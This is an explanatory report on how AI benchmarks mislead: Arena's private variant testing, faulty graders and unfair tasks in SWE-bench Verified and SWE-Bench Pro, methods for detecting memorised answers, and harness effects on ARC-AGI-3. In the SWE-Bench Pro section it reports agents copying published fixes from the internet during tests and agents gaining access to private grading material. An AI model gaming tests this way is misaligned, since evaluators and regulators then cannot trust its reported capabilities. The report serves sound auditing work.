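Arena users ask a question, see responses from two models and vote for the one they prefer (Reiter, 2025). Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started it in 2023. They turned it into a company in April 2025 and raised $100 million the next month, then another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Andreessen Horowitz, a lead investor in the first round, has also invested in xAI and Mistral, whose models Arena ranks. Arena now sells evaluation services to some of the companies on its leaderboard.

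The most detailed criticism of Arena came out in the month Arena became a company. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They combined Arena's published data with conversations they collected from the site, in which they asked anonymous models who had made them. This let them identify models that developers were testing privately.

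Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. Arena allowed developers to test several variants and publish the score of only one. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of all the voting data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Arena had stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, but its official list of retired models had only 47.

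The effect of private testing is partly a matter of luck. Suppose a developer enters N equally good variants and publishes only the best score. On average, that score will be too high by

bias = m(N) × σ

where σ is the standard error of one variant's score and m(N) is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. For one variant, m is 0. For 10 it is about 1.5, and for 27 it is about 2.0. With a standard error of 10 points, choosing the best of 27 identical variants would add about 20 points. Random differences of roughly this size do occur. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, the scores came out 17 points apart.

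In a simulation, they estimated that testing 10 variants could raise the best score by about 100 points. By the formula above, this requires a spread among the variants of roughly 65 points, far more than the noise in one well-measured score, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters like each variant. Whether that is unfair depends on which variant the developer releases. If it releases the one voters preferred, the score describes a real product. But Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, points out that voters tend to reward features like bulleted lists and answers of a particular length, which may have little to do with a model's quality.

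Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena's leaderboard, where it reached second place, but did not release that version. The version people could download later ranked around 32nd. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made clear that the experimental model was customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of that model's head-to-head results, added the public version to the leaderboard and changed its policies.

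Arena rejected much of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public for a year, that every developer could use them, and that a developer who submits fewer models has not been treated unfairly. It disputed the assumptions of the paper's simulation. It also objected to a widely repeated claim that access to Arena's data could improve a model's results by up to 112%, because that figure came from a separate automated test, not from Arena's votes.

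The reply is strongest on the size of the effect. Votes cast after a release also gradually correct an initial score that was too high by luck. The reply is weaker on disclosure, since readers of the leaderboard could not see how many variants a developer had tried. Equal permission to test variants also does little for a small developer that can't afford to build 27 of them. The critics had an interest too. As Willison notes, they acknowledged in the paper that some of them had submitted models to Arena, including several from the company Cohere.

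Anyone about to rely on Arena, as the Polymarket contracts do, would find it useful to know how many private variants the developer tested for each published score. Without that number, a 10- or 20-point lead over a model that was entered once is hard to interpret.

### How few makers, and how well they maintain their tests

There is less choice of benchmarks than their number suggests. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. Only 7 are in its "Popular" tier, for tests that the field treats as standard or cites heavily. It classes the GitHub repositories of 137 benchmarks (70%) and the Hugging Face datasets of 96 (49%) as stale.

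These figures probably overstate abandonment. Solanke does not define "stale", and a fixed list of questions with a correct answer key can go years without an edit. A benchmark that runs software needs more upkeep because its outside dependencies change, as they did for nine Terminal-Bench tasks. The figures do show that a user who finds an error in one of these tests may have nobody to report it to. The number of new safety benchmarks peaked at 57 in 2023, so many of their makers have had time to move on to other work.

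System cards show which tests developers use. For Grok 4.5, xAI reported five outside tests of biological and chemical capability. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, made three of them: LAB-Bench, an open-ended version of its ProtocolQA section, and BixBench. SecureBio made the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety, and a group led by the Center made WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

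One way to express this concentration is the effective number of makers,

n = 1 ÷ Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of the tests from maker i. It equals the actual number of makers if each made the same share, and approaches 1 as a single maker dominates. For shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, n is 2.3. If the Center for AI Safety counts as the maker of both the virology test and WMDP, n falls to 1.9.

Two other developers used tests from the same organisations in older cards. OpenAI used SecureBio's virology questions and FutureHouse's ProtocolQA for GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic used the virology test and parts of LAB-Bench for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, along with tests it had commissioned from several contractors. SecureBio and FutureHouse supplied evidence on biological risk to all three companies, so an error in one of their answer keys could affect three release decisions.

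Hacking tests were less concentrated, but more of them were private. xAI used CyberGym, which academic researchers made, and its own HackerBench. OpenAI tested GPT-5 mainly with its own challenges. Anthropic used the public benchmark Cybench and challenges from a security firm then called Pattern Labs. An error in a private test is less likely to affect other companies, but outsiders are less likely to find it.

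Counting organisations can miss links between people. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023 and is an author of the virology test, WMDP and MASK. This is not evidence of a fault in any of these tests, and an adviser would naturally recommend tests he knows well. But an auditor who wants a second opinion on xAI's models should look for at least one test unconnected to the company's advisers.

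The risk of relying on one maker for several tests depends on how the tests are used. Suppose every maker has a 10% chance of closing in a given year, independently of the others. If one maker supplies all five tests in a portfolio, there is a 10% chance of losing all of them. With five separate makers, that chance falls to 0.001%, but the chance of losing at least one test rises to 41%. A company whose staff weigh several tests together should therefore prefer five makers. For a contract that depends on one named test, the chance of losing that test is 10% either way.

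How likely each maker is to close can matter more than how many makers there are. If the five separate makers were neglected projects, each with a 50% chance of closing, an average of 2.5 tests would survive the year. If one well-funded maker with a 10% chance of closing ran all five tests, an average of 4.5 would survive. However, the user would have a 10% chance of losing every test with the single maker, compared with 3% with the five separate ones.

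Good upkeep costs money that a maker may never earn back. Esposito and Zhang describe this with a standard argument from economics. A private maker that collects only a fraction α of a valid test's value to society will keep investing until

α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

where I is the amount invested, B is the test's validity, V is its value to society and C is the cost. The left side is the maker's share of the benefit from a little more investment, and the right side is what that investment costs. Because α is less than 1, the maker stops too early. Regulators, forecasters and competitors all use a public benchmark without paying for it, so α could be very small.

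The argument assumes that the maker profits from accuracy. A maintainer whose customers are the developers it ranks may earn more from a flattering test than from a valid one. Esposito and Zhang also draw some of their evidence from micro1, a company that supplies expert workers for AI evaluation and would benefit from more spending on such evaluation.

A user who distrusts a benchmark's maintainer has few alternatives. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations outside the leading AI companies should do continuous testing. They give six examples of bodies that already do part of this work: METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research, RAND itself, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Two of the six depend on governments, and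 at least one of the others has taken money from a developer whose models it tests.

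## Checking a benchmark for faulty grading and leaked answers

Even a competent and independent maintainer can publish a test with mistakes. To find the mistakes, an auditor has experts solve and review a sample of the items, and looks for correct answers that the grader rejects and wrong ones that it accepts. The auditor then checks whether models have memorised the solutions. Most of the evidence on how often these problems occur comes from coding benchmarks, especially SWE-bench Verified.

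### Choosing items and reviewers

An auditor can estimate the error rate of a whole benchmark from a random sample of its items. If 10 of 100 randomly chosen items have faults, the true rate is probably between about 6% and 17%. If none of 60 randomly chosen items has a fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

Auditors can also check the items that strong models keep failing. Faults are more common among these, since a wrong answer key and a very hard question both produce repeated failures. But the fault rate in this group overstates the rate for the whole benchmark, which is

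E = h × p + (1 − h) × q

where h is the share of items in the hard group, p is the share of those items with faults, and q is the share of the remaining items with faults.

Experts should try each item before they see the official answer. Someone who reads the answer first may not notice that the question omits a requirement the answer depends on.

### Correct answers rejected and wrong answers accepted

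Suppose a model truly solves a share a of the tasks. If the grader rejects a share r of correct solutions and accepts a share w of wrong ones, the published score is

m = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × w

Suppose a model solves 70% of the tasks (a), and the grader rejects 10% of correct solutions (r) and accepts 20% of wrong ones (w). The score is 69%, close to the true 70%, although the grader has given the wrong verdict on 13% of the tasks. As models improve, they produce fewer wrong solutions, so wrongly accepted ones offset less of the loss from rejected correct ones, and a perfect model would score only 1 − r, or 90%. Wrongly rejected answers are the greater danger when a benchmark is used to rule out a dangerous capability, while a customer who wants to know whether the model's work is good should worry more about wrongly accepted ones.

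The easiest checks are to run the official solution, which should pass, and an empty answer, which should fail. A more demanding check is to submit an answer that is almost right. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit that used this check and counted a fault only after running a counterexample through the real grader. In τ²-bench, a test of agents that use tools, the graders for 33 of the 146 tasks correctly rejected an agent that did nothing, but accepted an almost-right answer. In another 24 tasks, an agent could do nothing and still pass the part of the grading that compares databases. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the graders for six of 66 tasks accepted corrupted output.

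Finding correct answers that a grader rejects takes more work, because someone has to write a different correct solution. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did this for SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training agents. They concluded that the tests for 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%) rejected a valid fix. Running the fixes confirmed that the tests rejected them, but the models had to judge whether each fix was reasonable, and they disagreed about 128 tasks.

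A model used as a grader can make mistakes that have nothing to do with the answers. Anthropic used an older Claude model to grade answers to questions about charts and scientific figures, and found that it sometimes failed to give its verdict in the required format. This artificially lowered the scores, so Anthropic changed the grader and retested its earlier models.

### How OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified

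Each task in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives an agent a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it stood before the fix. The agent writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The grader then runs tests that the agent never sees. Some should pass only if the patch fixes the problem, and others check whether the patch has broken anything else.

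OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench as one of several tests for the "Medium" risk level in the Model Autonomy category of its Preparedness Framework. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI explained that the benchmark underestimated what models could do. In one task, for example, the agent could pass only by reproducing the exact wording of a warning message, which the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not see.

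To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of them. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if even one found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. The developers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions, and some tasks had both problems. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators then chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified.

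OpenAI's GPT-4o, run in the best open-source harness, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Some of the increase came from the new benchmark's larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. Anyone who had used the original benchmark to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy would have relied on a score that was much too low.

OpenAI also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, since the tasks came from public projects. Its reviewers could make the tests fairer but had no way to remove the published fixes from other companies' training data.

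### The audit of 138 hard tasks

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

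They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. In roughly 49 of these, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the solution. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so a working fix with a different name would fail. In another 26 or so, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One of these tasks described a single bug, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

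The figure of 59.4% is not the error rate of SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI chose these tasks for being hard. They make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so the formula for the whole set gives

E = 0.276 × 0.594 + 0.724 × q = 16.4% + 0.724q

If 5% of the other 362 tasks had faults, the overall rate would be 20%. Even if none did, the rate would be well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

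o3 consistently solved the other 362 tasks, so their tests accept at least one solution that a model can find. If these tasks have faults, the more likely ones are leaked solutions and tests that accept bad code. An audit of tasks that models fail is a poor way to find either.

### Whether maintainers would accept the passing solutions

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR looked for bad solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 tasks, and decided whether they would accept each one into the project. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

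The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

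That doesn't mean the grader was wrong about half of them. Some patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and tests ought to catch both. But the maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the benchmark doesn't claim to measure. The models also had only one attempt, while human developers usually get comments and revise their work. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of these problems.

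The choice of grader had a larger effect on the models' time horizons, here meaning the length of task they can complete half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the automatic tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. METR considers these estimates less stable than those in the original 2025 research on time horizons, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrower range of lengths. Still, a forecaster who relied on the automatic tests and assumed the model could handle 50-minute jobs would be far too optimistic.

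METR also had maintainers review some patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks. They would have accepted a patch in only one case, which seems hard to reconcile with the faults that OpenAI found in most of its hard tasks. However, METR did not choose these patches at random, and with only 27 cases the true acceptance rate could be as high as 19%. The two groups also asked different questions. A test can be unfair even if the patch that failed it was also bad, and METR's maintainers could reject a working patch for its style.

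### Looking for memorised solutions

Leaked solutions make unfair tests harder to notice. A model that has memorized the original fix may use the function name that the tests expect, and so pass a task that a good programmer who hadn't seen the fix would fail. No single method reliably detects this.

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a maintainer puts in a benchmark's files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. An evaluator can also ask a model to complete the string, and a model that succeeds has probably seen the files or something that quoted them. Both methods miss copies that lack the string. People often copy questions without it, and SWE-bench's fixes were public in the original projects before the benchmark existed. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for canary strings and that maintainers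 protect published data with a password.

**Text comparison.** A developer can search its own training data. When Anthropic did this for CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts from research papers, it found most of the questions and their answers, although it had filtered out the test's images. Outsiders can only compare a model's output with the official solution. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software from a specification, does this with

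containment = |G ∩ R| ÷ |G|

where G is the collection of all 12-token sequences in the model's code and R is the same for the original code. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on between 24 and 30 of the 186 tasks, while eight other models never did. A low figure is weaker evidence, because a model can remember how a fix works and write it differently. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports little overlap between models' passing solutions and the official ones, but acknowledges that this does not prove the absence of contamination.

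A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers should do worse on new questions of the same difficulty. To check for this, Anthropic changed 100 CharXiv items to give each a different answer, for example by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all scored higher on the new versions, so leaked answers probably gave them little help. Anthropic also found many images from the MMMU-Pro test in its training data. It could not easily write equivalents for most of those questions, so it left the test out of its report on Claude Mythos Preview.

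Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. The scores of four models fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 points. To check whether the disguise had simply made the tasks harder, the researchers applied it to tasks that were newer than the models, and there the scores held up. The effect of familiarity is therefore

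(drop on old tasks) − (drop on new tasks)

This probably understates the effect of leaked solutions, since the bug stays the same and a model might still recognise it.

**Splits by date.** An evaluator can compare a model's scores on items published before and after its training cutoff. Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after its cutoff, so it could not have memorised the solutions from its training data. But newer items may be harder or easier than older ones, and the Olympiad has only six problems. Evaluators can't use this method within SWE-bench Verified because all its tasks are older than current models.

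In a **recall probe**, the evaluator tries to get a model to recite a task's solution without seeing the code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could change its approach as it went. It had seen the official solution, so when a model seemed to recall a lot, a separate model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.

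All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for one task from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave a task's description and solution from its ID alone. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks for which each model did this. In a similar experiment, Chen and colleagues had human experts reveal each problem a little at a time. Every model they tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and reproduced parts of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%.

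Some of what looks like a model's memory of a benchmark is good guessing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites research in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% for projects outside the benchmark. A recall probe can also miss memories that appear only while the model works on the code, and it doesn't show whether a memory changed the score.

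A simpler way to check a test of web research for leaked answers is to run it without web access. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with its tools and 24.0% with neither tools nor time to reason. Some of the correct answers it gave without tools came from long deductions, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% accuracy among short responses a better upper bound on memorisation.

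### The 84% ceiling

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. It had a commercial interest in doing so, since Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. But its evidence included faults in tasks that anyone can inspect, and it reported that its own model, like others, had memorised solutions.

The audit also gives a rough limit on the score that a model could earn fairly. If nobody can solve the 82 faulty tasks without inside knowledge, the maximum is

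(500 − 82) ÷ 500 = 83.6%

This is lower than two of the forecasts for 2025, the 85% in *AI 2027* and the median of 88% in the AI Digest survey. The next table shows how many faulty tasks a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass to reach each score.

| Score | Tasks passed | Faulty tasks among them, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 80.9%, the best at the end of 2025 | About 405 | 0 |
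| 83.6%, the estimated ceiling | 418 | 0 |
| 85%, predicted in *AI 2027* for mid-2025 | 425 | 7 |
| 88%, the survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 | 440 | 22 |
| 93.9%, Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 | About 470 | 52 |

A model that scored 80.9% without passing any faulty task would have solved 97% of the sound ones. The slow progress in late 2025 may therefore have been due more to the test than to the models. The forecasters made their predictions before anyone had measured how much the faulty tasks limited scores, so part of their error may also have come from misjudging the test.

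Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9% shows that the ceiling is not absolute. The model must have passed at least 52 of the 82 faulty tasks, or 63%, if Anthropic ran the same tasks with the same tests. There are several ways this could have happened:

- It remembered details that the tests require. OpenAI had already seen GPT-5.2 solve 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew which later version of the software had introduced it.
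- It guessed what the tests wanted, perhaps by following the project's naming habits. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be passable without any memory of the fix.
- The reviewers were too strict, and some of the 82 tasks are fair.

Anthropic tested the first explanation by having a Claude model compare each patch with the official one and estimate the probability that the solution came from memory. It then removed every task on which a patch from any of its models looked suspicious and recalculated the scores. At its main setting, which removed between 8% and 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench tests, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead on SWE-bench Verified had been 13.1 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement.

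This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was the better programmer, but it doesn't show that the model could fairly solve 94% of such tasks. Anthropic also noticed that Mythos Preview scored about the same with or without the suspicious tasks, while the older models scored lower when they were included. It said this was consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder ones. If a developer reported results on the 82 faulty tasks separately, a score above 84% would be much easier to interpret.

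Small score changes near a benchmark's ceiling can greatly change forecasts. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a commenter estimated time horizons from SWE-bench Verified scores. Raising the score from 80.8% to 93.9% increased the estimated time horizon at a 50% success rate from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method, because the results "could really be anything" if the benchmark's ceiling is unknown.

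The ceiling that faulty tasks put on scores matters even more for a safety threshold. If a company had promised in 2024 to add safeguards once a model scored 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a model that solved every task except the faulty ones would never have triggered them.

### Faults in the recommended successor

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI's harder coding test, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) adopted it for a public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says one reason was to "ground AI safety discussions."

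The first warning came a day after OpenAI's announcement, in a LessWrong essay titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. It reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the relevant feature. In one task, the tests wrongly required the operator "is not one of" to behave exactly like "is one of". A commenter who had audited the whole set judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, and had reported this to the maintainers but received no reply.

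OpenAI then audited the benchmark, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The 445 tasks that passed the filter did not get the deeper review, so more may be broken.

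Subtracting 30% from 100% would give a ceiling of 70%, which models had already passed. One reason is that some faults make a task easier, such as a test that checks too little. An auditor should count these separately from faults that make a task too hard. In the agents' review, weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks. Leaving those tasks out of the subtraction raises the ceiling to about 77%, still below the best score. As with SWE-bench Verified, models must have passed some tasks that the reviewers considered unfair.

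The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Datacurve, which makes the competing test DeepSWE, found that SWE-Bench Pro's graders were wrong on about a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. Datacurve benefits if developers abandon SWE-Bench Pro, but several other audits also found widespread faults.

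In October, a team from Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI published a repaired version of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. That figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because it includes 223 tasks in which the team changed only the files that run the grading. Without these, the total is 257 tasks, or 35%.

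Their method is worth copying in other audits. An AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and official solution. The team also ran strong coding agents on every task and had a model judge whether the agent or the task caused each failure. This second check found 39 tasks that appeared faulty but that the first had missed, because some faults show up only when the tests reject a capable agent's reasonable solution.

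Human engineers then examined all 200 flagged tasks, which took 404 hours, or about two hours each. They rejected the complaint in 45 cases, so a fully automatic audit would have changed or removed many sound tasks. If the instructions were at fault, the engineers rewrote them. Another engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the official solution, had to solve the task from the new instructions. The team kept the repair only if that solution passed. If the tests were at fault, the team usually removed the task, because a new test would measure something different.

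The results suggest that faults in the benchmark caused many of the earlier failures. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every system they tried had failed 18 of these before the repair, and all the frontier systems solved 15 of those 18 afterwards. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on all 642 remaining tasks. However, the tasks are still public and older than the models, so memorised fixes may account for part of that score.

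Answers can also leak during a test. Before the repairs, one frontier model copied published fixes from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those results held up after the team blocked the site. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing gained access to private grading material. Dan and colleagues now cut off agents' internet access during the test and grade their patches on a separate, clean system.

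### Wrong answers in expert-level tests

Question-and-answer tests avoid the problems of running code, but they still need a correct answer key, which is difficult to write for the 2,500 expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam. In 2025, FutureHouse checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them. This is probably partly because the makers kept questions that leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong official answer easily passes that filter.

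The questions and answers are also widely available online, so a model that is allowed to search the web may find them. Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the exam, uses a Claude model to check transcripts for signs that the tested model found an answer online, and marks confirmed cases as wrong. Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7% under these rules. The rules don't address answers the model saw in training or errors in the answer key.

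Before FrontierMath's launch in 2024, Epoch AI had mathematicians recheck a sample of the problems, and they found errors in about 1 in 20. Most of the problems are private, which limits leaks but prevents outsiders from repeating the check. Early estimates of this kind can be too low. Epoch AI estimated an error rate of 5–10% for SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI later found faults in at least 16% of the tasks. Anyone relying on a private test should ask the maintainer when experts last checked the answers, and whether they looked at the problems the best models still get wrong.

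## Fixing the version, the harness and the scoring rule

Even a sound benchmark with no leaked answers can give the same model two very different scores, because the result also depends on which tasks the evaluator ran, how it ran the model, and how it calculated the score from the outcomes. Anyone who wants a score to mean the same thing a year later has to write those choices down.

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes tests of abstract reasoning, published a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a model has to learn without instructions. The record below combines details from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and its testing policy.

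| What to record | Entry for this score |
|---|---|
| Item list | The "Semi-Private" games, which are not public |
| Version | ARC-AGI-3, with the revision of ARC Prize's public testing code |
| Model and setting | GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort |
| Harness | "Standard", in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write |
| Tools | No code execution or web search |
| Attempts | One run, with no averaging |
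| Compute budget | $26,098 spent |
| Grader | Number of actions, compared with a human baseline |
| Date | September 2026 |

The entry for the grader matters because the 62.7% score depends on how many actions the model needed compared with people, and readers could mistake it for the share of games the model solved. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

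Scores also depend on which items are used. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's leaderboard but 13.3% on the public games in the same official harness.

A record should give the amount the evaluator spent, because the stated budget limit may not have applied. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, but all 12 of its published results for GPT-6 Astra cost more, from about $17,000 to $50,000.

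The number of attempts can matter more than any of these. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of solving each task on each attempt, and the evaluator gives it five independent attempts. The average success rate is 75%. If one success is enough, the score is

1 − (1 − 0.75)⁵ ≈ 99.9%

and if all five attempts must succeed, it is

0.75⁵ ≈ 23.7%

Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gap is usually smaller. But evaluators use different scoring rules. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes averaging over repeated attempts for most tests, but the company's data analysis test gives credit only for tasks that a model solves in all five attempts.

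### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's developer designed for managing long tasks. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the hidden reasoning from earlier requests and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue it.

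In November 2026, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but only with the special setup, as Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026*. With the Standard harness it scored 70.3%, a figure from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

ARC Prize published a more detailed comparison for GPT-6 Astra in September:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
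|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting hardly affected the score with the adapter, but changed it by up to 45 points with the Standard harness. Low reasoning effort scored lower than none with that harness, though chance may explain part of this because ARC Prize doesn't average its scores over several runs.

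OpenAI had already objected to the official harness in July. It found that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI argued that these settings match how people use its models in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool.

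The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that it uses a standard approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games without them. In September it began reporting both results.

Each side is right about a different use of the score. A buyer who will run the model with OpenAI's memory features learns more from the adapter's score. A researcher comparing models from several companies under the same conditions needs the Standard harness, because the adapter's result also depends on how well each company built its features. For a rule-out, the adapter's score is the relevant one, but it may still understate what the model can do. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every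 level.

Mixing the two harnesses exaggerates progress. News coverage, including TNW's, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, from the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. The same mistake is easy to make with ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists GPT-6.2's 100.00% and GPT-5.6's 7.78% in the same column.

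### A threshold of 75%

Suppose a government agency had agreed with OpenAI in the summer of 2026 to review GPT-6.2 Astra before wider release if the model "scores 75% or more on ARC-AGI-3". The model scored 100% with the adapter, which would require the review, and 70.3% with the Standard harness, which would not. Both scores are genuine, and the agreement doesn't specify which one counts.

The following wording would have settled it:

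> The model reaches the threshold if ARC Prize tests it on the ARC-AGI-3 Semi-Private set with the Provider Adapter harness and publishes a score of at least 75.0% from any single run, at any reasoning effort, by 30 November 2026. Results from other harnesses do not count.

Under this text, the agency reviews the model, but it would not have to if the parties had written "Standard" instead of "Provider Adapter". The agency should prefer the adapter, because the review is meant to cover what customers could do with the model, and they can use the same features. A forecaster asking which company has the best model under equal conditions might reasonably choose the Standard harness.

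The phrase "at any reasoning effort" also matters, because without it a company could stay well below a threshold by submitting only a low-effort run, as GPT-6 Astra's Standard scores show. Counting the best of several runs gives the model more chances to reach the threshold by luck, but in a safety review a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger.

### Epoch AI's new harness and the 16 missing tasks

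On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI replaced the harness it uses for SWE-bench Verified and upgraded the software environments and token limits. It reports that scores improved significantly. It labelled the new setup version 2.0.0, retested key models and removed older results from its default graph. If it had left them in, the graph would have shown a jump in February that came from Epoch's own software.

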